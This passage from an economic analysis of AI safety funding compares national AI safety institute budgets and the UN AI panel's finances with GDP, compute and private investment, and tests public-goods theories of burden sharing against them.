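Even the largest of these sums is trivial for the government concerned. The American share of the UN's regular budget in 2025 was $707 million (Better World Campaign, 2025), so the notional $506,000 is about 0.07% of that share. Britain's $92,000 is a small fraction of the £1.1 million to £1.4 million it probably spent on the second edition of the International AI Safety Report.

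Germany, Japan and Spain, which together pay 14.5% of the UN regular budget, provide all the known voluntary support from governments. The United States and China pay the most into that budget but have provided no known voluntary support.

### What compulsion changes

In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, a government contributes less when others contribute more, which the UN scale doesn't allow. If Japan paid for more AI research, Canada would still owe 2.543% of the regular budget, and voting against the panel did not reduce the United States' share. The rates also adjust to economic growth without relying on governments to volunteer more. China's rate was 15.25% before 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues*, and is now just over 20%.

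A fixed percentage also makes extra work cheap for small members. Suppose another $1 million of research by the panel would be worth $10,000 to Singapore. Singapore would not fund the work alone, but it would pay only $4,790 of the bill, so it would gain by voting for the increase. The United States would gain only if the same work were worth more than $220,000 to it.

Large payers therefore have a reason to keep the total down. Although small members could outvote them in the General Assembly, where each country has one vote whatever it pays, the UN needs the large payers' money, which gives them influence beyond their votes. The disagreement about who pays then becomes one about how much to spend, and a phrase like "within existing resources" is a convenient way to settle it. The evidence does not show that any particular government insisted on that phrase for the panel.

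### Arrears, late payment and the next review

A compulsory contribution solves the free-riding problem only if states pay it. The main penalty for not paying is mild. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its General Assembly vote only once its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two full years. On the day the Assembly appointed the panel, it noted that Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to bring their arrears back below this limit.

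When Guterres presented his 40 candidates for the panel, a reporter asked how an organisation with no money would support them. He said he expected to find funding because the subject was of global interest, and told member states to pay their dues. Another reporter asked why he thought the United States would pay. Guterres replied, "Obligations are obligations" (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). Member states are legally obliged to pay, but he has no means of collecting the money. If the United States paid nothing, the gap would be almost as large as if all 27 EU members paid nothing.

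A US threat to withhold money from the panel is more credible than such a threat would be in the alliances that Olson and Zeckhauser studied. The US government says it does not want the panel, and its officials could read the panel's reports even if the US paid nothing.

Until mid-2026, the UN's financial rules made late payment more damaging. The UN had to credit unspent money in its budget back to its members, even if they had never paid that money in. If the budget was $100, members paid $90 and the UN spent $85, it had $5 left in cash but owed its members $15. On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly agreed, on a trial basis, that the UN will return unspent funds only when it has the cash, which in this example means $5. The change, which Guterres had sought for almost a decade, limits the damage from unpaid dues but does not make members pay them.

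Both kinds of shortfall could affect the panel. If assessed contributions arrive late, the UN bodies that lend it staff may need those people elsewhere. If donors lose interest, the panel could lose its travel money and in-person meetings. UN bodies also compete for a shrinking pool of donations, as Oweke notes, so the two fundraisers in the digital office are competing with other parts of the UN.

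Guterres has other plans for AI that would need much more money than the panel. His proposed Global Fund on AI would help developing countries acquire skills and computing power, and a report he submitted in 2025 examined voluntary ways to finance this, according to the United Nations. The fund is development aid, so it is not part of the panel's cost. When he launched the panel's report in July 2026, he also promised proposals to help countries build the capacity to deal with AI, but he did not say what these would cost or who would pay, according to the United Nations transcript.

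Governments can settle the panel's funding at the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when they may decide whether to continue the panel. The same session is due to consider the formula for assessed contributions, because the present rates expire at the end of 2027.

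## Spending set against GDP, compute and firms

Britain spends about $19 on its AI safety institute for every $1 million of its GDP, more than any other payer with a usable figure. The United States spends about 31 cents. Across seven payers, larger economies tend to spend a smaller share of GDP, the opposite of what Olson and Zeckhauser found for NATO. But several of the budgets are rough estimates, and seven observations are too few for a firm conclusion.

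### Seven budgets in dollars

The table covers 2026, or the financial year closest to it. France appears as part of the EU. Kenya is missing because it has no known budget for an institute. In 2024 CSIS noted that Kenya had not yet said clearly whether it would set one up. Australia's institute opened only in 2026, so it serves as a check on the results.

| Payer | Best estimate | In dollars | Range in dollars | What the other end of the range assumes |
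|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £60 million | $80 million | $80–121 million | A quarter of the new £120 million arrives in 2026–27 |
| Japan | ¥8.8 billion | $55 million | $4–55 million | An ordinary year, with about ¥600 million |
| European Union | €9 million | $10 million | $10–28 million | The whole AI Office counts |
| United States | $10 million | $10 million | $10–56 million | All of NIST's AI work counts |
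| Canada | C$10 million | $7 million | $7–14 million | The second C$50 million adds C$10 million a year |
| South Korea | ₩6 billion | $4 million | $2–7 million | Staff numbers and costs are lower or higher |
| Singapore | S$5 million | $4 million | $2–8 million | A fifth, or all, of the Digital Trust Centre's work concerns AI safety |

The conversions use $1.34 to the pound, the rate in Reuters' report of October 2026. The other rates are rounded assumptions for 2026: $1.15 to the euro, ¥160 and ₩1,480 to the dollar, 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar and 78 to the Singapore dollar. A 10% error in any of them would not change how the seven rank by spending relative to GDP.

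The best estimates total $170 million, almost four-fifths of it from Britain and Japan. The Japanese figure needs the most caution because it is a one-off sum. The table has no row for the International AI Safety Report, because AISI's budget probably covers it, or for the UN panel, because its donors' contributions are unknown.

### Earlier comparisons

In 2024 CSIS found that most institutes in the network had about $10 million a year and 20 to 30 staff. Britain was already an outlier, with about £50 million ($65 million). The Biden administration had asked for another $47.7 million for the American institute and related AI research in fiscal 2025, but the institute's budget stayed at $10 million.

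The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) went further, arguing that the United States had announced less than Britain, the EU, Canada or Singapore. That ranking compared totals covering different numbers of years, and the length of the EU's period was an assumption. The advocacy group acknowledged that the American budget would be "middling at best" on an annual basis. In cash terms, the American centre is still in the middle of the table, roughly level with the EU's safety unit.

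CSIS also suggested that members who invest more in the network should have more say in it, and expected this to favour Britain and the United States. If votes were proportional to 2026 spending, Britain would have 47%, Japan 32% and the United States 6%.

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the American centre's $10 million was about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, the same fraction as in the table. It would fall to about one-thirteenth if AISI's budget rose to £100 million and Congress left the American centre's unchanged.

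### Spending relative to GDP

In October 2025, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) projected 2026 GDP of $31.8 trillion for the United States and $4.46 trillion for Japan, according to Коваленко's *World's largest economies in 2026 ranked by GDP*. The other GDP figures below are rounded approximations for the same year. All are at market exchange rates.

The seven payers spend $170 million and have a combined GDP of $67.9 trillion.

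Britain's burden ratio is its share of that spending divided by its share of that GDP:

1. Share of spending: $80 million ÷ $170 million = 47.1%
2. Share of GDP: $4.2 trillion ÷ $67.9 trillion = 6.2%
3. Burden ratio: 47.1 ÷ 6.2 = 7.6

For the United States:

1. Share of spending: $10 million ÷ $170 million = 5.9%
2. Share of GDP: $31.8 trillion ÷ $67.9 trillion = 46.8%
3. Burden ratio: 5.9 ÷ 46.8 = 0.13

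| Payer | GDP | Spending per $1 million of GDP | Share of spending | Share of GDP | Burden ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $4.2 trillion | $19.0 | 47.1% | 6.2% | 7.6 |
| Japan | $4.5 trillion | $12.2 | 32.4% | 6.6% | 4.9 |
| Singapore | $0.6 trillion | $6.7 | 2.4% | 0.9% | 2.7 |
| Canada | $2.4 trillion | $2.9 | 4.1% | 3.5% | 1.2 |
| South Korea | $1.9 trillion | $2.1 | 2.4% | 2.8% | 0.8 |
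| European Union | $22.5 trillion | $0.44 | 5.9% | 33.1% | 0.18 |
| United States | $31.8 trillion | $0.31 | 5.9% | 46.8% | 0.13 |

Britain spends the most relative to GDP. Even if Singapore's whole S$10 million annual grant to its Digital Trust Centre counted as AI safety, Singapore would spend about $13 per $1 million of GDP. Matching Britain would take nearly S$15 million a year, which Singapore would reach only if IMDA's own AI safety work cost almost S$5 million a year on top of the grant.

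The United States would have to spend about $606 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of GDP. It would need about $141 million to reach a burden ratio of 1 if the other six budgets stayed the same. The administration's request for $27 million would raise American spending to 85 cents per $1 million of GDP. Obernolte's $100 million would raise it to about $3.10, slightly more than Canada spends relative to its GDP.

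American defence, energy and intelligence agencies could plausibly be spending enough on unpublished testing to close the $70 million cash gap with AISI. Closing the gap relative to GDP would take almost $600 million, even if British agencies spent nothing beyond AISI's budget.

### Do larger economies pay a larger share?

Olson and Zeckhauser's prediction implies that states with a larger GDP tend to spend a larger share of it. Spearman's rank correlation between GDP and the share spent is −0.43 for the seven payers, compared with 0.490 in the NATO data for 1964.

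Leaving out Britain makes the correlation more negative, at −0.60. Britain's economy is the middle one of the seven by size, so its high spending pulls the correlation neither up nor down. The negative result comes from the two largest economies, the United States and the EU, which are at the bottom of the spending ranking. Leaving out either one changes the correlation to −0.09. Leaving out both changes it to +0.60, because Japan and Britain spend larger shares than Canada and South Korea. The pattern among the five smaller economies is therefore roughly the one Olson and Zeckhauser predicted, but it depends on Japan's one-off budget. With Japan's ordinary budget, the correlation among the five is −0.30.

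These results change too much when one or two payers are left out to establish a general rule. If GDP had no connection with spending shares, a correlation of −0.43 or lower would still appear among seven payers about 18% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, a correlation among seven observations is significant only if it is above 0.79 or below −0.79. NATO's correlation of 0.490 would not be significant either if the alliance had only seven members.

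The calculation is also biased toward a negative correlation, because it compares GDP with spending divided by GDP. If all seven payers spent the same sum, the correlation would be −1. The fixed costs of running an institute have a similar effect, but subtracting an illustrative $3 million from every budget only changes the correlation from −0.43 to −0.40, so fixed costs of that size do not explain the result.

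Small errors in GDP have little effect on the correlation. Britain's and Japan's economies are close enough in size that a movement in the yen could reverse their order, which would make the correlation −0.39. Adding Australia, with about $5 million of spending and an economy almost the same size as South Korea's, gives roughly −0.35.

Larger economies tend to spend more in dollars but less as a share of GDP. The rank correlation between GDP and dollars spent is 0.65, although Britain and Japan both outspend the United States and the EU.

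### Wider definitions of the budgets

The choice of which spending to count could affect the comparison more than any error in GDP, especially for the American and European budgets. The table shows the effect of changing one or two assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | UK burden ratio | US burden ratio | Correlation, all seven | Correlation without the UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates | 7.6 | 0.13 | −0.43 | −0.60 |
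| All NIST AI work counts ($56 million) | 6.0 | 0.55 | −0.39 | −0.54 |
| The whole EU AI Office counts ($28 million) | 6.9 | 0.11 | −0.43 | −0.60 |
| Both of these wider definitions | 5.5 | 0.51 | −0.39 | −0.54 |
| Japan in an ordinary year ($4 million) | 10.9 | 0.18 | −0.75 | −0.94 |
| Singapore's whole centre counts ($8 million) | 7.4 | 0.12 | −0.57 | −0.77 |

Counting all of NIST's AI work changes the American ratio most, raising it from 0.13 to 0.55. Even on this generous definition, the United States spends only about half its proportional share. Counting the whole AI Office raises the EU's ratio from 0.18 to 0.45 but doesn't change its rank.

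Japan affects the correlation most. In an ordinary year, its burden ratio would be about 0.5 instead of 4.9, and the ranking by spending share would be almost the reverse of the ranking by size. With that lower ratio and without Britain, the correlation would be −0.94, which is statistically significant. But the Japanese government intends to expand its institute, so past spending may be a poor guide to future spending.

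No combination of figures within the payers' ranges produces the positive relationship that the exploitation hypothesis predicts. Even the combination that best suits the hypothesis, with high figures for the United States, the EU and Japan and low figures for South Korea, Canada and Singapore, gives a correlation of exactly zero. Britain comes first at either end of its range.

### Compute instead of GDP

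GDP measures what a country could afford to spend, while compute comes closer to measuring its role in AI. The American contribution looks much smaller still when set against US compute.

The most detailed national figures on compute come from a dataset by the research group Epoch AI. The Federal Reserve's *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (2025) gives Epoch's totals for several countries in July 2025, and the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) adds one for the EU. Neither paper has separate figures for Canada, South Korea or Singapore, which leaves only four funders to compare. Compute is measured here in quintillions (10¹⁸) of operations per second.

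| Payer | Observed compute, July 2025 | Share of compute | Share of the four's spending | Burden ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,120 | 90.9% | 6.5% | 0.07 |
| European Union | 84.5 | 6.9% | 6.5% | 0.94 |
| Japan | 20.0 | 1.6% | 35.5% | 22 |
| United Kingdom | 7.9 | 0.6% | 51.6% | 80 |

Measuring spending against compute instead of GDP changes the EU's position most. The EU pays far less than its share by GDP but almost exactly its share by compute, because Europe has a large economy and few AI data centres. The more compute a payer has, the less it spends per unit of compute (rank correlation −1), though with four payers this exact ordering would occur by chance once in 24 times.

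Britain's ratio of 80 is too uncertain to take literally. Epoch AI, which no longer maintains the dataset, estimates that it covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, because companies do not disclose many of their data centres. It considers the overall distribution broadly representative, but the figures are less reliable for a country with few recorded systems. The British total more than tripled in June 2025 alone, from 2.5 to 7.9. The American total is also uncertain: the later Federal Reserve publication gives 1,401 for July 2025, which would raise Britain's ratio to 99.

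A large undercount of Britain's compute would not change the conclusion. If it had ten times as much compute as the dataset records, and the other three figures were correct, its ratio would still be about 8.5.

The Top500 list, an older source, provides a rough check. It ranks the most powerful supercomputers that their owners have submitted, including many built for science. The Federal Reserve's national totals from the November 2023 list include Canada. In a group of Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, those totals again give Britain the highest ratio, at 29, and the United States the lowest, at 0.08, with Canada at 5 and Japan at 2.4.

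All these figures are also out of date. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing power behind AI models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The Federal Reserve's total of announced projects implies that, if companies finished them on time, American capacity would grow sevenfold between July 2025 and December 2026, and European capacity threefold. The American safety budget stayed at $10 million, so it has probably fallen even further behind the country's compute.

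### Where compute stands and who owns it

A data centre in one country can belong to a company from a second and serve customers in a third. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a system's location does not determine who uses it, since many can be used remotely through cloud services. It also finds that companies' share of AI compute rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, so a government cannot use or sell most of the compute in its country.

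Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States. The estimate is based on customs records and Chinese production data, so it does not depend on companies announcing their data centres. It is close to the three-quarters in the older dataset. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

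The two percentages are nearly the same but measure different things. The five companies own data centres abroad, and other American companies also own compute, so the total American share by ownership is probably well above 71%. Measuring by ownership would lower the American burden ratio further and reduce the compute attributed to Britain and the EU, where American cloud companies own much of the infrastructure.

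Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share of the world's compute at about 5%. That figure includes Norway, so the EU's own share is lower. The forecast assumes Europe's share will rise to 8% in 2028 and fall back to slightly above 5% by 2031. If so, the EU's safety spending could stay roughly in line with its compute while remaining far below its share of GDP.

### Frontier developers and private investment

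There seems to be no standard count of frontier developers by headquarters. The count would depend heavily on which developers qualify as frontier and on how to classify a company like Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American parent. Under any reasonable definition, most of the leading developers outside China are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

A count of models is a weak measure of AI capacity because it gives a small model the same weight as one that cost a hundred times as much to train. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) uses Epoch AI's data to count 104 new large language models from the United States in 2024–25. Its next figures, 62 and nine, appear to be for China and South Korea, and Britain seems to have two. MUFG also notes that about 70% of the most compute-intensive language models of recent years came from the United States.

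Private investment is easier to compare. According to Stanford's figures, which the Federal Reserve reproduces, it totaled $471 billion in the United States, $28 billion in Britain, $15 billion in Canada and $6 billion in Japan from 2013 to 2024. There is no EU total, but Germany, France and Italy together had about $26 billion. For the four countries with their own budgets in the comparison, the burden ratios are 32 for Japan, 9.7 for Britain, 1.6 for Canada and 0.07 for the United States. Japan overtakes Britain because its private investment is so small. In an ordinary budget year, Japan's ratio would be only about 3.5.

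Investment figures cover money that investors put into private companies, so they may miss much of what Google or Microsoft spends on AI from its own revenue. They probably understate the American lead as a result. A total that starts in 2013 is also a poor guide to which countries attract investment now.

The datasets cover different groups of states, so burden ratios from one cannot be compared directly with those from another. Comparing only Britain and the United States avoids this problem. The table gives British spending as a multiple of American spending, adjusted for each measure of size.

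| Measure | CAISSI only ($10 million) | All NIST AI work ($56 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 8 | 1.4 |
| Relative to GDP | 61 | 11 |
| Relative to private AI investment, 2013–24 | 134 | 24 |
| Relative to observed compute, July 2025 | About 1,100 | About 200 |

Unlike the other gaps, the cash gap depends on a debatable choice, because it nearly disappears if all of NIST's AI work is counted. GDP is the fairest of these measures for testing Olson and Zeckhauser's theory, since they used national income, and it has the most reliable data. Relative to GDP, Britain spends at least 11 times as much as the United States.

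### China's missing budget

China has the second-largest national economy and the second-largest stock of AI compute, but no comparable safety budget. The New York Times lists it among the countries with institutes similar to Britain's. The closest counterpart is probably the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing research bodies that began work in 2025. Its costs would be spread across its members' accounts, as INESIA's are in France, and there seems to be no published total. State laboratories and regulators may also test models, so even a budget for the association might not cover all of the state's spending on AI safety.

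Counting China in the group, with a GDP of $20.7 trillion and a budget of zero, would raise Britain's burden ratio from 7.6 to 9.9 and the American ratio from 0.13 to 0.16. China almost certainly spends more than zero. It would need to spend only about $6.5 million a year to match the United States as a share of GDP, and about $394 million to match Britain.

China's budget is missing, but including it could not make the correlation positive. With the best estimates for the other seven, the correlation would be between −0.62 and −0.26 whatever China spends.

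The gap in the data is still serious because the hypothesis is mainly about a group's largest members. Apart from the United States, the only very large payer in the comparison is the EU, which is not a state and whose safety unit's budget is an estimate. If China spent several hundred million dollars a year, the low American figure would look like one country's choice. If it spent very little, all three of the largest economies would be paying less than their share.

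China's size is also harder to establish than that of the other payers, and whether it or the United States should count as the largest member depends on the measure used. At market exchange rates, Statistics Times (2026) puts the American economy $11.2 trillion ahead of China's in 2026. After adjusting for price differences, China's is ahead by 11.7 trillion international dollars.

Estimates of Chinese compute vary even more. Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world total at about 11% by electrical power but only about 5% by chip performance, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. Smuggling adds uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that high-end chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all Chinese compute.

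## Whether British spending contradicts the prediction

British spending on AI safety contradicts the exploitation hypothesis if GDP is the measure of a state's size. A defender of the theory could reply in five ways: Britain cares more about the problem, its institute brings it private benefits, the total level of AI safety isn't simply the sum of what each state contributes, American companies pay the American share, or the United States is free-riding on Britain. Private benefits probably explain the most, but nobody has measured them independently of the spending they are supposed to explain.

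### The case that the prediction fails

The British and American institutes together spend about $90 million a year. If the two governments split that in proportion to GDP, the United States would pay $79.5 million and Britain $10.5 million. The real figures are almost exactly the reverse, whereas the hypothesis predicts that the United States would pay more than its proportional share.

The exceptions in NATO were much milder. Portugal devoted 7.7% of its income to defence in 1964, but that was about $0.2 billion, against $51 billion for the United States. Britain's defence budget, the second largest in the alliance, was a ninth of the American one. Several small allies now spend a larger share of GDP on defence than the United States does, but none comes close to it in cash. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, puts expected spending for 2026 at $850 billion for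 the United States and $634 billion for all the European allies and Canada combined.

Olson and Zeckhauser claimed only that larger members pay larger shares on average, so one pair of countries can't refute that claim. But the EU, the other very large payer with a usable figure, also has a far smaller share of the spending than of GDP.

### Whether Britain cares more

Olson and Zeckhauser call the member that values the common good most the "larger" one, so Britain could be the larger member despite its smaller economy. The two-state model from the worked example shows how much the two states' tastes would have to differ for this to be true.

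Let a be the weight that the United States gives to AI safety and b the weight that Britain gives to it. Alone, Britain would spend b times its income. The United States adds nothing if that already covers the total it wants, which is a times the sum of its own income and Britain's contribution. So it pays nothing when

a·Y(US) ≤ (1 − a)·b·Y(UK),

or, rearranged,

b/a ≥ Y(US) / [(1 − a)·Y(UK)].

The weights are a few millionths, so 1 − a is practically 1. With GDP of $31.8 trillion for the United States and $4.2 trillion for Britain, the threshold is about 7.6. At weights this small, the government that would spend more on its own pays the full amount. If Britain would spend $80 million on its own, the United States pays nothing as long as it would have spent less than that on its own.

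Different preferences can explain why Britain pays most of the $90 million total, but not why the United States pays $10 million. In the model, both governments contribute to a total of that size only if the sums they would have spent alone are within about $2,200 of each other, which would be an extraordinary coincidence.

Defence spending in NATO shows how far spending shares differ when countries have an independent reason for different tastes. Poland spent 4.48% of its GDP on defence in 2025 and the United States 3.22%, according to NATO estimates reported by Euronews. For 2026, ICDS gives 5.33% for Lithuania, 5.11% for Estonia and 4.92% for Latvia. All four countries border Russia, so their geography alone would predict that they worry more than Spain. Yet even Lithuania's share is less than 1.8 times the American one. Spending shares don't measure tastes directly, because each ally's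 budget already allows for what the others provide. Still, Britain's share of GDP for AI safety is about 61 times the American share, and Britain has no equivalent of a border with Russia, since a dangerous model released in California can reach London and Chicago on the same day.

If Britain does care more, there should be signs of it outside AISI's budget, and there are a few. Conservative and Labour governments have both funded the institute, and Britain is the only known cash funder of the International AI Safety Report. But the 2025 Spending Review planned a smaller budget for AISI, and Britain was not among the named donors to the UN panel. American budgets also fit this explanation poorly. The Biden administration asked for much more money than the institute received, and the Trump administration renamed the institute and changed its purpose. The appropriation was $10 million under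 both, so if preferences determine the budget, they must be those of Congress.

Olson and Zeckhauser also suggested that a state's attitude depends on its size. Small states, whose sacrifices barely affect the outcome, would drift towards neutrality, while large ones would stress the urgency of the struggle. In AI safety, Britain, a middle-sized state, convened the first summit, and the United States, the largest, declined to back the latest scientific report. Explaining British spending by British attitudes therefore contradicts this part of their account.

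The small sums involved make a sevenfold difference in tastes more plausible. AISI costs about 0.002% of British GDP. A government could easily multiply an AI institute's budget by seven because a prime minister took an interest in the subject, but it could not do the same with its defence budget. Rishi Sunak's interest may be a large part of the explanation, and it has nothing to do with the size of his country.

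### Private benefits from a common good

Economists developed the joint product model because NATO stopped behaving as Olson and Zeckhauser's simplest model predicted. Sandler and Murdoch (2000), in *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond*, divide the results of defence spending into three kinds:

- deterrence, above all from nuclear weapons, which protects every ally at once
- protection during a conflict, which an ally can partly deny to others and which thins out as the same troops cover a longer border
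- benefits for the spending country alone, such as Britain's operations in Northern Ireland and the Falklands

The model depends on the share of benefits that a country can keep for itself. When that share is low, small allies have little reason to pay. As it rises, allies' spending becomes a poorer substitute for a country's own, so countries of every size have to buy more of their own protection. Small members should then exploit large ones less, and each country's share of the costs should move closer to its share of the benefits.

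The two-state example shows how strong this effect can be. With incomes of 100 and 20 and a weight of 0.1 on the common good, the poorer state contributed nothing. Suppose now that the poorer state also gets a private benefit from its own contribution, g. Its satisfaction becomes

0.1·ln(Q) + c·ln(g) + (0.9 − c)·ln(x),

where Q is still the total provided by both states, x is what the poorer state keeps for everything else, and c is the weight on the private benefit. The richer state gets no private benefit and still contributes 10 − 0.9g.

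| Weight on private benefit (c) | Poorer state pays | Richer state pays | Share of own income, poorer and richer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% and 10% | 10 |
| 0.05 | 1.4 | 8.7 | 7% and 8.7% | 10.1 |
| 0.10 | 2.7 | 7.5 | 14% and 7.5% | 10.3 |
| 0.20 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 26% and 5.3% | 10.5 |
| 0.39 | 9.7 | 1.3 | 48% and 1.3% | 11.0 |

A private benefit with half the weight of the common good is enough to make the two states spend nearly equal shares of their income. To outspend the richer state in cash, the poorer one must give its private benefit more than twice the weight of the common good. To spend seven or eight times as much, as Britain does, it must give the private benefit about four times the weight. The total in the last row is only a tenth higher than in the first, because the richer state cuts its contribution by almost as much as the poorer one raises its own.

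Britain plausibly gets private benefits on this scale. AISI gives ministers expert advice, early access to models and standing with developers that they would otherwise lack. HM Treasury presented the October 2026 package as a way to reduce British dependence on other countries. Private benefits also account for the American $10 million, since a government that wants its own analysis of Chinese models will pay for it whatever Britain spends.

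The United States should also have private benefits, probably larger ones, because it has most of the leading developers and more investment to protect. The reply therefore works only if Britain gains more from an extra dollar. It could, because the US government can summon the head of an American company or call on its own national laboratories, while the British government needs something to offer before a foreign company will show it an unreleased model. But nobody seems to have tested this argument about how the two governments get access.

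If the explanation is right, governments should spend most on results they can keep for themselves. Much of the evidence fits. Japan wants guides and certification that help its industry, Singapore tests models in the languages its citizens speak, and AISI keeps a good deal of its research private. Britain's most public contributions fit less well. Britain gives away its testing software, funds researchers anywhere in the world and pays for a scientific report that anyone can copy. According to the model, a small state should be least willing to pay for these things.

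Olson and Zeckhauser argued that because military forces also bring private benefits to the country that maintains them, allies that distrust one another may maintain larger forces. A decline in friendship can therefore make an alliance stronger, although the allies coordinate less well. The same could happen with AI, since Britain and Japan have more reason to pay for their own testing if they doubt that Washington will share what it learns.

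### NATO since the original test

Early studies of NATO supported the exploitation hypothesis, but many later ones did not. Sandler and Murdoch report that every earlier study of 1950–66 found a significant positive correlation between an ally's GDP and the share of GDP it spent on defence. In 1967 NATO replaced its threat of immediate nuclear retaliation with flexible response, a strategy that relied much more on conventional troops. After that the correlation was no longer significant, except in 1973. Sandler and Murdoch then tested 15 allies for every year from 1988 to 1999 and found no significant correlation, even after adjusting for income per head and the length of exposed borders.

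They also compared each ally's share of NATO's military spending with its share of the benefits, which they roughly estimated by averaging its shares of NATO's GDP, population and exposed borders. In 1990 the Netherlands paid 1.47% of the spending and received 1.54% of the benefits, while France paid 8.45% and received 6.39%. They found no systematic difference between the two shares in any year of the 1990s. With only 15 to 18 allies, this is fairly weak evidence that the shares match, but it fits the joint product model better than the original one.

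A similar comparison would count against the joint product explanation of AISI. Britain pays nearly half of the seven payers' total spending, but no obvious measure of benefit gives it a share close to that. For the explanation to hold, Britain would have to receive benefits that statistics don't capture, such as expertise and influence.

Sandler and Murdoch also predicted that exploitation would return as NATO took on peacekeeping and crisis management, whose benefits reach countries that did not pay. Kim and Sandler (2020), in *NATO at 70*, found clear evidence of exploitation for 2011–17, both in defence budgets and in a broader measure of security spending. Sandler co-wrote both the prediction and the test, but the result is still stronger evidence than an explanation devised after the fact, because a different result would have counted against the theory.

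Kim and Sandler (2024), in *NATO Security Burden Sharing, 1991–2020*, added foreign aid and UN peacekeeping to military spending because these also contribute to the allies' security. They found that allies reduced their combined spending when others increased theirs. This is consistent with the absence of exploitation in the 1990s because the two studies tested different things. When others spend more, every ally can cut back, but the small ones need not cut back the most.

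Evidence from a larger set of alliances is less favourable to the theory. Alley (2021), in *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances*, examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little evidence that members with a small share of their alliance's GDP free-ride. Statecraft Lab (2021), a University of Virginia research group, suggests that allied security may be less of a public good than the theory assumes, or that members bargain over contributions.

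*Moving NATO Burden Sharing into the Future* (Runje and Kotarski, 2026) found that allies' military spending rose with their GDP between 1990 and 2019. That supports only the weaker claim that richer states spend more money.

These results make Britain's spending less surprising than it would be from the 1964 figures alone. The link between size and effort has appeared and disappeared within a single alliance, depending on what its members were buying. But none of these studies reports a middle-sized ally outspending the largest one in cash.

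### When contributions don't add up

The exploitation hypothesis assumes that a dollar from one state adds as much to the total as a dollar from another. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other cases. In a weakest-link case, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets. If several landowners each maintain part of an island's sea wall, whether the island floods depends on the lowest part. In a best-shot case, only the largest contribution counts. If ten laboratories each develop a vaccine and one vaccine is excellent, the nine weaker ones add little.

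These rules change the incentive to free-ride. A landowner who neglects part of the wall floods along with everybody else, while a laboratory that gives up loses nothing if another succeeds. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, having participants choose their contributions in turn. As the theory predicts, free-riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule.

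Model testing is closest to best-shot when the task is to find one particular fault. Once AISI finds a way around a model's safeguards and the developer fixes it, a second institute adds nothing by finding the same one. But models have many faults, and testers look for them in different languages and areas of risk, so a Singaporean test in Malay adds to what a British test on biological weapons finds. Testing as a whole is therefore a sum of many best-shot problems. The International AI Safety Report is a purer best-shot case, which may explain better than private benefits do why only one government pays for it.

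The best-shot rule makes it easier to explain why Britain pays. Under this rule the United States gains nothing by adding a little to British testing. It can use the British results for free or pay for a better programme of its own. In the two-state model, the better programme raises American satisfaction by a·ln(U/B), where U is what the United States would spend alone and B is what Britain spends. Paying for the programme lowers that satisfaction by about a when a is very small. So the United States uses the British results as long as ln(U/B) is below 1, which means U is less than about 2.7 times B.

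With Britain spending $80 million, the United States would pay nothing even if it would have spent up to about $217 million alone. The necessary difference in tastes falls from 7.6 to about 2.8. But within that range, it is also stable for the United States to pay for everything and Britain to pay nothing. The theory then no longer predicts which state pays, and the outcome depends on history. Britain already had a research team at work when the first two institutes opened, and this head start may be part of why it became the main provider.

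Each government with an institute seems to want expertise at home, which the best-shot model alone does not explain. Under that model, other governments would close their institutes or concentrate on subjects that Britain neglects. Some have specialised, as with Singapore's language tests and the work by Canada and Australia on AI-generated content. But Japan wants an institute comparable to AISI, and several institutes study many of the same risks.

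The weakest-link rule cannot explain the British budget. If the least thorough institute determined everyone's safety, Britain would gain nothing by spending more than the others and would be wasting most of its $80 million. The rule may instead apply to developers, since one company that releases a dangerous model can cause harm everywhere, however careful its competitors are. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. AISI can test these companies' models but cannot make the companies improve them, so better testing alone does little to raise the lowest standard.

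### Companies' own safety work

The comparison of public budgets leaves out what American frontier developers spend on testing their own models and employing safety researchers. These companies would have to spend about $596 million a year on this work for the United States to match Britain's spending relative to GDP.

Estimates fall on both sides of that figure. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people, their total cost, including the computing they use, is $300 million at $1 million each or $600 million at $2 million each. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale*, a weak source, gives a global range of $700 million to $1.25 billion and warns that it depends heavily on how safety is defined. A related estimate on the same site puts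 current spending at around $500 million. A global total may include charities and governments as well as American companies.

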